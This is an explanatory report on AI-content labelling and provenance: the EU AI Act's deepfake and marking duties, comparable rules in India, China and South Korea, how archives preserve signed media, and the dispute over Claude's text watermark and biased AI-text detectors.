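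Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, someone who makes a deepfake has to notify viewers only if she is acting professionally. The Act excludes individuals who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, such as making deepfakes in a personal capacity and posting them on social media, an example the European Commission gives. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as professional. A student who dubs a minister for fun therefore doesn't need to add a notice, while a comedian with advertising revenue may need one for the same video. Viewers are equally likely to believe either one, so the distinction is an odd way to prevent deception, but it does protect casual speech. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, understood an earlier draft to cover some individuals who spread deepfakes on matters of public interest. The July text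 lists personal deepfakes on social media as excluded.

The Act covers deployers outside the EU who can foresee that people in the EU will see their deepfakes, and the Commission says this includes those who post them on the open internet. An American satirist who earns a living from such videos may therefore have to give EU viewers a notice. It is unclear how a European authority would collect a fine from her.

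The duty does not apply to platforms and people who merely pass on someone else's deepfake, because they are not deployers, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The account that reposted the Susan Dell video as genuine would not have breached Article 50, because it had not made the video. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and suggests prominently marking deceptive media, whatever technology produced it, as one way to do so. That could cover a misleading cut made without AI, which Article 50 does not cover.

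### Which edits need no mark

Article 50 frees a tool from the marking duty to the extent that it assists with standard editing, which the European Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. It also frees a tool that does not substantially alter the material or its meaning. A program that can do both small and large edits has to mark only the large ones. The Commission's examples draw the line like this:

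| Kind of change | No mark needed | Mark needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Spelling, grammar, minor polishing, translation | Summaries, and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Light and colour | Minor colour correction, sharpening, colourising a black-and-white picture | Extreme changes that alter the picture's message |
| Objects and backgrounds | Removing dust spots, deleting or obscuring a background | Removing or adding people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
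| Faces and bodies | Blurring faces, removing red-eye | Replacing a face, changing body shape or skin colour |
| Sound | Noise reduction, equalisation | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
| Format | Conversion, compression, rescaling | Composites that change how people or events appear |

Article 50 would probably not require a photo with a dust spot removed to carry the kind of mark that led Instagram to label the Istanbul street scene in 2024.

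The line depends on what an edit means, but software has to apply it at export. An editing program cannot tell whether a man removed from the edge of the frame was a passer-by or a lobbyist whom the minister denies having met. Article 50 does not stop a cautious provider from marking every edit, which is cheaper than judging each one. If platforms then turn those marks into labels, photographers' ordinary edits will be labelled again, as they were in 2024, although the law exempts them.

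### What counts as a deepfake

An edit can need a machine-readable mark without producing a deepfake. Under the Act, AI-made or AI-altered sound or pictures are a deepfake only if they meet four criteria:

1. They closely resemble their subject, though they need not be identical to it.
2. The subject exists.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", such as an animal.
4. They would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

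The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist, because a fake of an invented person can also deceive people. This is sensible policy, but a court may find it hard to reconcile with the text. The broad reading also extends the rule to satirists who invent ministers. The rule still excludes implausible scenes, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese.

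Most disputes will probably be about whether media falsely appears authentic. The Commission considers how realistic the media is, what message it carries, where people will see it, and what they expect there. The maker's intentions don't matter. If the audience is likely to include children or older people with little experience of AI, media may count as falsely appearing authentic if it would fool them. A maker who publishes to a limited audience doesn't have to plan for reposts she couldn't reasonably foresee.

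Small AI edits usually don't create a deepfake. The European Commission gives the examples of reducing noise, improving accessibility and removing a passer-by from the background, which barely affect whether people find the picture authentic. It is stricter about journalism, warning that substantial AI editing of background details may change what viewers believe.

### How satire must disclose AI

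Article 50 of the EU AI Act reduces the disclosure duty for a deepfake that is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The maker must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The European Commission defines satire as work intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour. It therefore does not matter, as it does in American copyright law, whether the joke targets the footage itself or a public figure.

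The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. Viewers must be able to recognise the satire from its style, setting or their own expectations, and anything ambiguous needs the ordinary label. The Commission always treats a piece that both informs and entertains as informative. That could hurt satirical news programmes, which often use a joke to explain a real policy.

The lighter duty therefore covers a fairly narrow range of works. A dub needs no notice if it is so absurd that nobody would believe it, because it is then not a deepfake. If viewers could easily take the dub for news, it is not evidently satirical and needs the full label. Deadpan satire gets this strictest treatment because it works by fooling people for a moment. The lighter duty applies to works in between, such as the Commission's example of an AI-altered image of a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his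 decisions.

The lighter duty concerns only the notice. Data protection law, copyright and the laws that protect a person's image or voice still apply to a deepfake of a living person. The minister may have a stronger complaint under those laws than under Article 50.

### What the Code of Practice adds

To show that they comply, companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Its section for providers specifies two layers of marking for images, sound and video: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the Code specifies only a watermark for it, and only above 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Critics dispute how well text watermarks work.

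Providers who sign the Code must also offer the public a free detection tool if the public is likely to see their systems' output, though they may restrict text detectors to experts. A comedian or captioner could use such a tool to check what a file reveals before publishing it. The Code encourages providers to keep privacy-sensitive details out of the metadata. The Commission goes further in its guidelines and advises against processing any information about a work's creator for marking or detection. This partly addresses the fear that AI marks will expose anonymous satirists.

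Signatories to the Code also promise to retain existing metadata marks in files that users feed into their systems, where technically feasible, and to forbid users from deliberately removing marks. Good-faith processing is exempt, such as changes needed to keep the metadata accurate. Open-source projects only have to mention the practice in their documentation. Signatories may not market tools whose purpose is to defeat the marks. This resembles the American ban on tools for breaking copy protection, except that the Code binds companies only if they sign it and users only through their contracts.

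Deployers who sign the Code agree to show a label made up mainly of the letters "AI", on the content itself and visible without a click. The EU supplies a free icon. Sound-only deepfakes need a short spoken notice at the start, or another audible signal if the deployer teaches the public what it means. Visual labels must be noticeable and readable, but the Code sets no minimum size, which makes it far less intrusive than California's font-size rule.

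The Code exempts evident satire from its general placement rules and gives it a separate commitment. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, summarises that commitment as a promise to disclose such deepfakes without hampering the work's display, enjoyment or normal exploitation, which hardly goes beyond the Act. Garina finds no detailed guidance on what the flexible disclosure should look like. She also expects uncertainty over which works qualify, and over the line between deepfakes and ordinary editing, until regulators start deciding cases.

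By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, 103 for the providers' section and 219 for the deployers', with some signing both. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed as providers. Adobe and Canva, whose tools came up in the photographers' complaints about Instagram, were not on the list. They must still obey Article 50, but they can show compliance in other ways and should expect more questions from regulators.

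### Three works under the EU rules

The minister's press conference can serve for all three examples. In an AI-voiced parody, the maker of the voice program must mark the sound, because imitating a particular person's voice is well beyond standard editing. The comedian's own duty depends on the speech and the setting:

- If the minister announces a tax on clouds, on a comedy channel, the dub is probably not a deepfake, and she owes no notice.
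- If the voice might fool a few people but the title and the punchlines make the satire plain, she owes the lighter notice. A line in the opening titles would seem to be enough, though no authority has confirmed it.
- If the minister calmly announces petrol rationing and the clip ends before any joke, she owes the full label.

The notice has to disclose the use of AI, so the word "parody" in the title, as in Kohls's Harris video, would not be enough by itself.

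Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a newspaper can use AI to make a minor colour correction to a photograph of a press conference without labelling it. The picture is not a deepfake, and the editing program does not have to mark it. If the newspaper used AI to darken the room so that a routine briefing looked like a midnight crisis, the program would have to mark the result, and the newspaper might have to label it. Article 50 would not apply if a photo editor made the same change by hand, because it covers only AI.

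An AI text paraphrase of the minister's speech cannot be a deepfake. The AI's provider must mark the paraphrase if the rewriting goes beyond polishing and changes the speech's style, structure and meaning. The publisher must disclose the use of AI if the text is meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest, which a minister's speech normally is. The publisher is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission requires the review to include fact-checking, and any substantive AI change after the review cancels the exemption.

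The lighter duty for satire covers only deepfakes, so a written AI spoof that comments on politics may need the same review or a label. The Commission also wants the name and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or editorial post to be easy to find. A blogger who earns money under a pen name could avoid publishing these details by labelling the text.

### India's carve-outs for editing and accessibility

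India amended its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning sound or pictures created or altered by computer that seem real and show a person or event in a way viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. This can include convincing fakes made without AI. The labelling duty does not apply to text.

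The definition leaves out three kinds of work:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression, if it does not materially change the meaning
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and teaching or research material, if it does not produce a false record
- changes made solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, if they do not alter any material part of the original

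These exemptions are in the rules themselves, so a captioner can rely directly on the accessibility wording. Many of the EU's examples are only in non-binding guidelines.

Satirists have no comparable protection. The comedian's dub needs a prominent label on any channel, unless it is too crude to seem real. Providers of tools that make synthetic media must embed a permanent identifier where feasible, and must not let users remove it or the label. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent users from making media that misrepresents a person's voice or statements in a way likely to deceive. The provider of a voice program might therefore block users from generating the minister's speech, because it cannot know whether the audience will recognise the joke. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their media is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer.

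### China's labels and the ban on removing them

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible label on output that could confuse the public, including cloned voices, swapped faces and AI-written text. They also require a hidden label in the file's metadata. The underlying 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" require the visible label only for services that generate content or significantly change it. A minor colour correction therefore probably doesn't need a visible label, but the 2023 rules also require hidden marks on content that users only edit with such services.

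Platforms must read the hidden labels and sort uploads into three groups. They label an item as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader does, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other traces of AI generation. An accurate photograph edited with an AI tool may carry such traces, so honest editors risk having their work labelled as suspected AI-generated.

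The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or to supply tools for doing so. This ban covers individuals as well as companies, so it is much broader than the commitments in the EU Code. The word "maliciously" gives some protection to a volunteer whose captioning program drops the metadata by accident. A user, such as an artist, may ask a provider for a file without the visible label, but must then accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must record the user's identity and keep that record for at least six months.

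Neither the Measures nor the 2023 rules exempt satire. But a Chinese comedian who mocked a minister would have far more to fear from the country's controls on political speech than from the label.

| Work | EU | India | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-voiced parody of a minister | Hidden mark, and a light notice if the satire is evident | Prominent label and permanent identifier if it seems real | Visible or audible label and hidden label |
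| News photograph with a minor AI colour correction | Nothing | Nothing | Probably a hidden label only |
| Published AI paraphrase of a speech | Hidden mark, and a notice unless someone reviews it and takes responsibility | No label, because it is text | Visible and hidden labels |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. AI businesses must disclose that their output is AI-generated when it is hard to tell from reality, but for artistic or creative work they may do so in a way that does not interfere with exhibiting or enjoying it. The law does not mention satire, so a Korean satirist would have to argue that a parody is creative expression. People who merely use AI products have no duty to disclose.

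### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026, but the duties are only four months old, and providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking output. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small businesses. If the comedian counts as a small business and takes in €40,000 a year, her maximum fine would be €1,200. Anyone who believes she has broken the rule may complain to the national authority, so the minister's supporters could still cause her trouble, but Article 50 does not let them claim damages as California's law did.

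South Korea has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China's internet regulator, by contrast, began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including missing labels, in April 2025, before the Measures took effect.

In India, platforms can lose their legal protection for users' posts if they knowingly allow synthetic media that breaks the rules. The February amendment also cut the time they have to obey an official takedown order from 36 hours to three, which makes them unlikely to work out whether a video is satire before removing it.

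## Can archives copy, migrate and restore signed media?

In the EU, an archive that converts a file to a new format does not have to mark the result as AI-altered. But the conversion still breaks the hard binding, so the broadcaster's manifest no longer matches the archive's copy. An archive can work around this by keeping an untouched original and converting, cutting and repairing only copies. Keeping signatures valid over time is harder, because a signature that passes every check today may fail in 2046 even if nobody has changed the file.

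### Which archival steps break the match

| Step | What changes | Hard binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving the broadcaster's own file | Nothing | Intact |
| Capturing the report from a social media feed | The platform has usually recompressed it already | Usually broken or missing on arrival |
| Copying the file to new storage | Nothing | Intact |
| Writing a catalogue number into the file | Metadata only | Depends on what the signer hashed |
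| Converting to a preservation format | Most or all of the bytes, even if the picture looks identical | Broken |
| Making a small access copy or a clip | Size, quality or length | Broken |
| Restoring damaged picture or sound | The content itself | Broken |

An archive can add a catalogue number to a signed file's metadata without breaking the hash match if the signer left ordinary metadata out of the hash. C2PA's specification has allowed signers of some file types to do this since May 2025.

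Archivists would not regard most of these steps as changes to the work. In *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from a community led by the Library of Congress, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) write that users accept new formats and access copies as long as the intellectual content stays the same.

The archive can sign a converted copy itself. In *【C2PA】ffmpegで変換して署名する*, the developer mohhh-ok (October 2025) converted one signed video with the free program ffmpeg and signed the result, listing the original as its parent. The new manifest also recorded that the original's time stamp had passed its check.

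Restoration needs a more careful record because it can change what people see or hear. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft guideline from a group of US federal agencies, distinguishes AI-assisted work, such as noise reduction, from AI-modified work, such as reconstructing missing sound. Suppose an archive's recording of a minister drops out for half a second and software fills the gap with a plausible word. The restored copy may now contain a "not" that the minister never said. A historian could not learn this from a note that someone "restored" the sound, so the record has to identify the half-second that the software invented.

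### The master copy and the checksum log

Archives had ways to handle most of this long before C2PA. They store the file as it arrived, called the master, and compute its hash, which archivists call a checksum. They keep the checksum in a separate log and recompute it at intervals and after every move. If one copy has decayed, staff replace it from another. The PREMIS metadata standard provides a structure for logging each later event, such as a conversion, with its date and the software used.

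A checksum log and a manifest's hard binding both use hash functions. The log suits an archive's own staff because it has no certificate that can expire, and they can recompute every entry with a stronger hash function before the old one weakens. Outsiders, however, have to trust the archive, and an insider who could change both the file and the log might hide a forgery unless another institution held a copy. A signed manifest lets outsiders check the file without asking the archive.

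Murray and Sternfeld name two benefits of Content Credentials for archives: a record of what AI did to a file, and verification outside the archive. An archive's records stay accurate inside the archive, but people who find a copy elsewhere don't see them, and the checksum can't verify a derivative. Murray and Sternfeld therefore treat C2PA as an extension of archival practice, not a replacement. It makes sense for an archive to protect the master with the log and sign the copies it releases.

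FADGI's draft shows that PREMIS and C2PA can share data by pairing PREMIS entries with entries in a C2PA manifest. A logged colour correction, for example, becomes the C2PA action "c2pa.adjustedColor". An archive with good logs could probably generate much of a manifest automatically. FADGI also says that institutions with no need for outside trust services may simply extend PREMIS.

### Will the signature still pass in 2046?

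A signing certificate may last only a year. With a trusted time stamp, the signature can still be verified after that, and under C2PA's specification the time stamp remains valid even after the time-stamping service's own certificate expires.

If the broadcaster didn't add a time stamp, the archive can add one later without changing the video. But it has to do so before the broadcaster's certificate expires, or the manifest will permanently fail validation. If the certificate lasts one year, the archive has less than a year after receiving the file.

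A time stamp also counts only if the service that issued it traces back to an authority on the checker's trust list. If C2PA dropped a defunct service from its list, a checker that used only that list would go back to checking the certificate against today's date and would reject the file.

Time stamps do not solve the problem of weakening signature algorithms. C2PA keeps one list of algorithms that software may use for new signatures and another of outdated ones that checkers must still accept on old files. A checker rejects anything signed with an algorithm on neither list, whatever its time stamp. If an algorithm is broken, keeping it on the second list could let forgers sign new fakes that look old, but removing it would make checkers reject every genuine signature made with it.

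The May 2025 specification allowed only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Musings on Digital Identity (2026), a blog on identity standards, reports a new internet standard that adds a quantum-resistant signature to COSE, the signature format C2PA uses. That makes quantum-resistant signatures easier to adopt for new files, but it does not protect files already signed.

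The archive can deal with those by signing the file again while the old signature still passes. Its software checks the file, lists it as an ingredient, records the result and signs with the newer algorithm. Someone in 2046 could then see that the archive had found the broadcaster's signature valid in, say, 2032. As with any edited file, though, they would have to trust the archive's check of the original.

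Signing again also conflicts with the rule that masters stay untouched, because embedding a new manifest changes the file's bytes and the checksum in the log no longer matches. The archive could store the new manifest in a separate file, but under C2PA's specification, checkers look for a separate manifest only when they find none embedded. An archive that wants both the original bytes and a renewed signature may have to keep two copies of each video, which is expensive for a large collection.

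Online repositories can also close. Some files contain only a link to a manifest stored elsewhere, and a watermark is useless without the service that looks it up. C2PA acknowledges in its implementation guidance that no single repository covers everything and that vendors are building separate ones. Archives should therefore download the whole manifest when they take in a file, check it, and keep the results. FADGI more generally advises institutions to plan how they would leave any outside service they depend on.

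### What libraries have tried so far

The Library of Congress started a working group on C2PA in January 2025 for government bodies, libraries, archives and museums. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists 14 questions the group wants to answer, including how to link a derivative to its original, how to build a history for files that arrived without credentials, and how to show that a redacted record is authentic. A reader objected that attackers can bypass C2PA and that simpler methods exist. The Library's staff replied that C2PA was only one of the options they were studying.

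The group has since produced the white paper. The Library's staff also worked on FADGI's draft, which came out for comment on 26 August 2026. The draft sets out four levels of maturity, from planning to testing whether the chosen method works. These are guidelines, and neither reports a trial of Content Credentials in a working archive.

According to Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner (2025), *2025 Content Credentials Progress Report*, Northwestern University Libraries wants someone who finds a stray image online to be able to trace it back to the library's catalogue. By December 2025 the library had mock-ups and a list of metadata fields but no test system. Its repository software did not record what it did to files, which is information a manifest would need.

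They hoped to sign with email certificates that the university could get free, although nobody on campus had ever issued one. C2PA's trust list now covers only certificates issued specifically for signing manifests, so an ordinary checker would return "Valid" at best. A university library with its own IT department is therefore in much the same position as a volunteer editing project.

The clearest test results come from ARCHANGEL, a project that ended in 2019 and did not use C2PA. Murray and Sternfeld describe how its team stored fingerprints of archived videos on a blockchain, a ledger that several institutions maintain together. The fingerprints came from the content, so the system could check for tampering even after a video had been converted to another format, which a hard binding cannot do. The team tested it on a small collection, and the ledger's block size limited the video to 256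 minutes. The system also needed several institutions with the staff and equipment to run it.

### Footage from before credentials existed

C2PA dates from 2021, so almost everything in a film archive was made without credentials. A platform that distrusted unsigned media would distrust Second World War newsreels as well as recent fakes. The earlier calculation about uploads applies even more strongly here, since hardly any genuine historical footage is signed. FADGI's draft similarly says that missing metadata in a stripped file signals a lack of provenance, not necessarily a fake.

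An exemption for old footage would be easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that a new fake dates from 1968. The archive's record is better evidence. C2PA's guidance lets an institution create a manifest for media of any age and store it outside the file. But if the archive signs a 1968 newsreel in 2026, the signature proves only that the archive vouched for the file in 2026. Evidence for the 1968 date must still come from the film stock, the paperwork and the chain of owners.

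FADGI suggests that institutions distinguish between information they have verified, statements from an identified source, and claims that nobody can check independently. A viewer would learn more from "date from the donor's label, unconfirmed" than from a "Trusted" result.

### Human rights footage: proof without exposure

An archive of human rights footage has to prove that a video is authentic and also hide who filmed it. If a witness films soldiers beating a prisoner and gives the signed file to an archive, a court may need the original, with its record of the time, place and device, while the public needs a version with blurred faces and none of those details.

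The archive can keep the full file offline as a master and publish an altered copy under its own signature. C2PA's guidance describes nearly the same arrangement, with a detailed manifest for internal use and a redacted one for the public. In the United States, a qualified person can compare hashes and certify that a copy matches the original. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have accepted such a certificate in place of live testimony on that point. The master and checksum log may therefore be sufficient in court without Content Credentials.

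The public copy can leak information. A manifest may include a thumbnail of each ingredient, and a thumbnail of the original could show the face that the archive has blurred. The original's manifest also contains the video's hash, which the rules do not allow anyone to redact. If soldiers seized the witness's phone and found the video still on it, they could use the hash to match it to the published record. An unredacted manifest left in an online store is also a risk.

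The safest public copy would contain only the archive's own manifest, with no earlier history. C2PA generally advises against replacing a file's manifests but accepts that publishers may sometimes want to leave only their own details. Viewers of such a copy would have to trust the archive, which is a reasonable trade-off for protecting the witness. A rule requiring every signed file to keep its full history would prevent this. Murray and Sternfeld add that a detail that seems harmless now may become dangerous later, especially if someone combines records from many collections.

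### What the law lets archives copy

Section 108 of US copyright law lets libraries and archives make up to three copies of a published work to replace one that is damaged, deteriorating, lost, stolen or in an obsolete format, if they cannot find an unused replacement at a fair price. They may not offer the digital copies to the public outside their premises. The section is less strict about television news programmes, which libraries may copy and lend in limited numbers. The broadcaster's report would probably qualify.

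An archive that converts other works before their format becomes obsolete often has to rely on fair use instead. The appeals court in HathiTrust did not decide whether preservation copies are fair use, because it was unclear whether the authors who sued had standing to raise the question. The EU's 2019 copyright directive is clearer. It requires member states to let cultural heritage institutions copy works in their permanent collections, in any format, as far as preservation requires, and contracts cannot override this right.

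Giving people access is legally riskier than making a preservation copy. In Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024), four publishers sued over 127 books that the Internet Archive had scanned and lent online. It normally lent no more copies at a time than it or its partner libraries held in print, though it lifted that limit for about 12 weeks in 2020. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that the lending was noncommercial but ruled that it was not fair use, because the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' own e-books and could replace them. A signed manifest showing that the scans were faithful would not have helped, because it would also have shown that they were good substitutes.

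Digital locks also restrict copying. An exemption to section 1201 lets libraries, archives and museums decrypt DVDs and Blu-ray discs for preservation, but only when the disc is damaged or deteriorating and the film is not reasonably available to buy or stream. The copies must stay on the premises. An archive therefore has to wait until an encrypted disc starts to fail before copying it, and some of the picture may be lost by then.

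Other exemptions cover software and video games that their makers no longer sell. Since 2021, archives have been able to give researchers remote access to preserved software other than games. In 2024 preservation groups asked for the same right for games, but the Librarian of Congress refused on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who was concerned about harm to the market for re-released old games. Researchers therefore still have to visit an archive to study its preserved games.

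## What happens to captions, dubbing and assisted writing?

A volunteer who captions a minister's press conference in a separate file can leave the signed video unchanged, as a careful archive does. Other accessibility edits have to change the picture or sound, so the file no longer matches its signature, as with any other edit. Since August 2026, some writing aids have created a different problem by putting a hidden mark in the text they correct.

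### Which accessibility edits touch the signed file

| Edit | Does it change the signed picture, sound or words? | Generative AI? | Label it could attract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burned-in captions | Yes, but a separate caption file would not | Usually no, though software may transcribe the speech | Usually none, or an AI notice if the editing program records the transcription as AI |
| Audio description | Only if someone mixes it into the soundtrack | If a synthetic voice reads it or a model writes it | AI label |
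| Sign-language overlay | Yes, unless the player shows a second video | Only for an AI-made signer | AI label for an AI-made signer |
| Contrast changes | Yes if exported, no if the viewer's screen makes them | Rarely | Usually none |
| Simplified text | Yes, it replaces the wording | Often | Text watermark, and sometimes an AI notice |
| Synthetic speech, including dubbing | Yes if it replaces the soundtrack, no if a screen reader speaks the text aloud | Yes, with most modern voices | AI label, or a deepfake notice if it copies the speaker's voice |
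| Restored voice | Yes if it replaces recorded speech | Yes | AI label or deepfake notice |

Separate caption tracks are less likely to invalidate the video's signature than burned-in captions, but they are easier to lose. Someone who saves a clip from a feed and reposts it usually leaves the caption file behind, which is a good reason to burn captions in. The broadcaster's signature doesn't cover a caption file someone else wrote, so a checker could return "Trusted" for a video whose captions change "can't" to "can".

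Sometimes a separate track is impossible. If a platform accepts only one soundtrack, a dubber has to replace the original. Audio description normally fits into gaps in the dialogue, but when the gaps are too short, the describer may have to freeze the picture, which makes the video longer.

Restored voices fit the labels worst. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress whose speech a neurological disease had badly damaged, addressed the House in an AI copy of her earlier voice, using words she chose herself. The EU's marking duty treats such a voice like the comedian's dub, so a platform that detects the mark could give both the same "AI" label. India's exemption for accessibility edits might not help, because it covers changes to an existing original, and a new speech has no original. A label reading "speaker's own words, AI voice" would give listeners the information they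 need.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and software draws one at random using those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" but is unlikely to be "sugary".

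A watermark changes the source of the randomness. In outline, following a summary by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, it works like this:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce numbers that look random.
2. These numbers give each candidate for the next token a score.
3. The software draws from the likely candidates in a way that favours high scores.
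4. Later, a detector that holds the key recalculates the scores and checks whether the text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

The mark is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates watermark detection with invented figures. In a paragraph with eight words the model could have replaced, seven match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in ordinary writing. Seven or more matches out of eight would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time, which is far too often to accuse anyone, but 70 or more out of 100 would happen only about once in 25,000 times. Watermarks therefore work poorly on short passages, and on passages with few replaceable words, such as computer code and statements of fact.

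Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and was already using in its Gemini models. The key determines which word is drawn each time, but over many different contexts each word appears about as often as it would without the key.

The technology writer John Gruber objected to watermarking in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and that a tool should always choose the best word instead of one that hides a clue. He described a simpler design, in which the model slightly favours words on a "green" list over those on a "red" one. But an unmarked model doesn't always choose the best word either, because it also draws at random among the likely ones. Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant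 difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between those answers and unmarked ones. Such ratings probably wouldn't capture the shades of meaning that bother Gruber, though it is hard to see why using a key to choose among likely words would handle them worse than an ordinary random draw.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

On 10 August 2026 Anthropic announced on a help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate, worldwide. It cited the EU's AI Act as the reason. It had signed the EU's Code of Practice in July, and it said it had no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. Users cannot turn the mark off. The page now lists 19 models that support it, including older ones.

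Much of the anger was about text that people had written themselves. The help page says that text may carry the mark even if Claude has only proofread, translated or summarised it. Complex's *Claude Could Put an Invisible AI Watermark on Writing You Wrote Yourself* quotes Peter Harrell, a lawyer and visiting scholar at Georgetown, who said it seemed "ridiculous" to mark human writing as AI because of a copy edit. It also quotes the political scientist Maya Sen, who dictates much of her work and uses AI to tidy the transcripts. She expected Claude to become much less useful to her. The article adds that commenters on the forum Hacker News pointed out that writers with dyslexia work in much the same way. Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* (2026) calls the policy "aggressively writer-hostile", and its writer, who uses Claude to proofread his books, began looking for another tool.

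Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, found that Anthropic marks grammar corrections even though the AI Act exempts them. Stan's explanation is that a watermark applied inside the model can't distinguish a full draft from a corrected comma. Anthropic isn't breaking the Act, because the exemption removes the duty to mark corrections but doesn't forbid marking them. However, writers who use Claude to correct their grammar don't benefit from the exemption.

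On 14 August Anthropic published the longer explanation of how the watermark works. It said the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a light proofread might leave too little to detect. It also said the watermark contains nothing about the user and cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this."

A rough calculation supports the company on light proofreading. If each word of a 1,000-word essay has an even chance of matching the key, an essay written without Claude will have about 500 matches, give or take 16. If Claude corrects ten words and all ten match, the expected total rises to 505, which nobody could tell from ordinary variation. If Claude rewrites the whole essay, 560 words might match, and chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in 10,000 essays. These figures are invented, and a real detector uses a more refined score, but the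 number of words Claude chose matters in the same way.

So Harrell probably has little reason to worry about a copy edit that changes a few commas. Sen's case is stronger, because turning dictation into prose can mean recasting whole sentences. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word, and so would a simplified version of an official letter for readers with learning disabilities. The burden also tends to be greater for people who need more help. If a fluent writer and a writer with severe dyslexia both ask Claude to correct an essay, the dyslexic writer's essay will usually end up with more of Claude's words and a clearer mark.

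### What a positive result could do to a writer

A mark does harm when people read too much into it. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, from the law firm Holland & Hart, warns that a brief a lawyer wrote and sent to Claude for grammar or style may carry the same type of signature as one Claude drafted. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* gives the example of a researcher who isn't a native English speaker and asks Claude to put hard-won findings into fluent English. The paper would carry the same mark as a list of productivity tips that Claude wrote from scratch. The philosopher who wrote the article supports watermarking but fears that people will treat the mark as proof of wrongdoing.

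*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) introduces a paper by Earp, Julian Savulescu and two other colleagues, which argues that even a perfect watermark would be a poor measure of a scholar's intellectual contribution, because the ideas may be entirely the author's when the wording is not. Forgers can also fake text watermarks, as they can video watermarks, and researchers have learned how by repeatedly querying a model. Text by someone who never used the model could therefore test positive, although somebody would have to frame them deliberately.

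There is still a case for the watermark. Some commenters on the Rands in Repose post said they didn't want to read anything AI had touched, even for proofreading, and a watermark gives them some of the information they want. Monash Lens also quotes a commenter who thought only people who wanted to lie would object. That is unfair to Sen, who had publicly described her use of AI. Her difficulty is that the watermark would disclose less than she already had.

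Limited access to the detector makes a false accusation harder to answer. Anthropic currently offers it in a private preview to selected companies and to eligible organisations such as regulators, police, news media, researchers and educational bodies. A university could therefore test an essay that the student had no ready way to check first. Earp also cites the scholar Räz's worry that detection makes AI companies judge authorship disputes that disinterested parties ought to settle.

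When Harrell, Sen and the Rands author complained, only Anthropic could run the test, so the false accusations they feared were predictions. None of them described a platform or publisher refusing a captioned video or a simplified text because of its provenance, which would be much stronger evidence that these controls suppress accessible versions.

### Detectors that judge by style

AI text detectors estimate from the writing itself, without a watermark key, whether a machine produced it. They often do this by measuring how predictable each word is. People who write plainly or in a second language tend to use more predictable words.

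The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of those essays as AI-generated, but were almost always right about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, also reports that the TOEFL essays were less likely to be flagged after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, while the American essays were more likely to be flagged after it simplified theirs. The second result suggests that detectors may also wrongly flag plain-language versions of documents, which use simple words on purpose.

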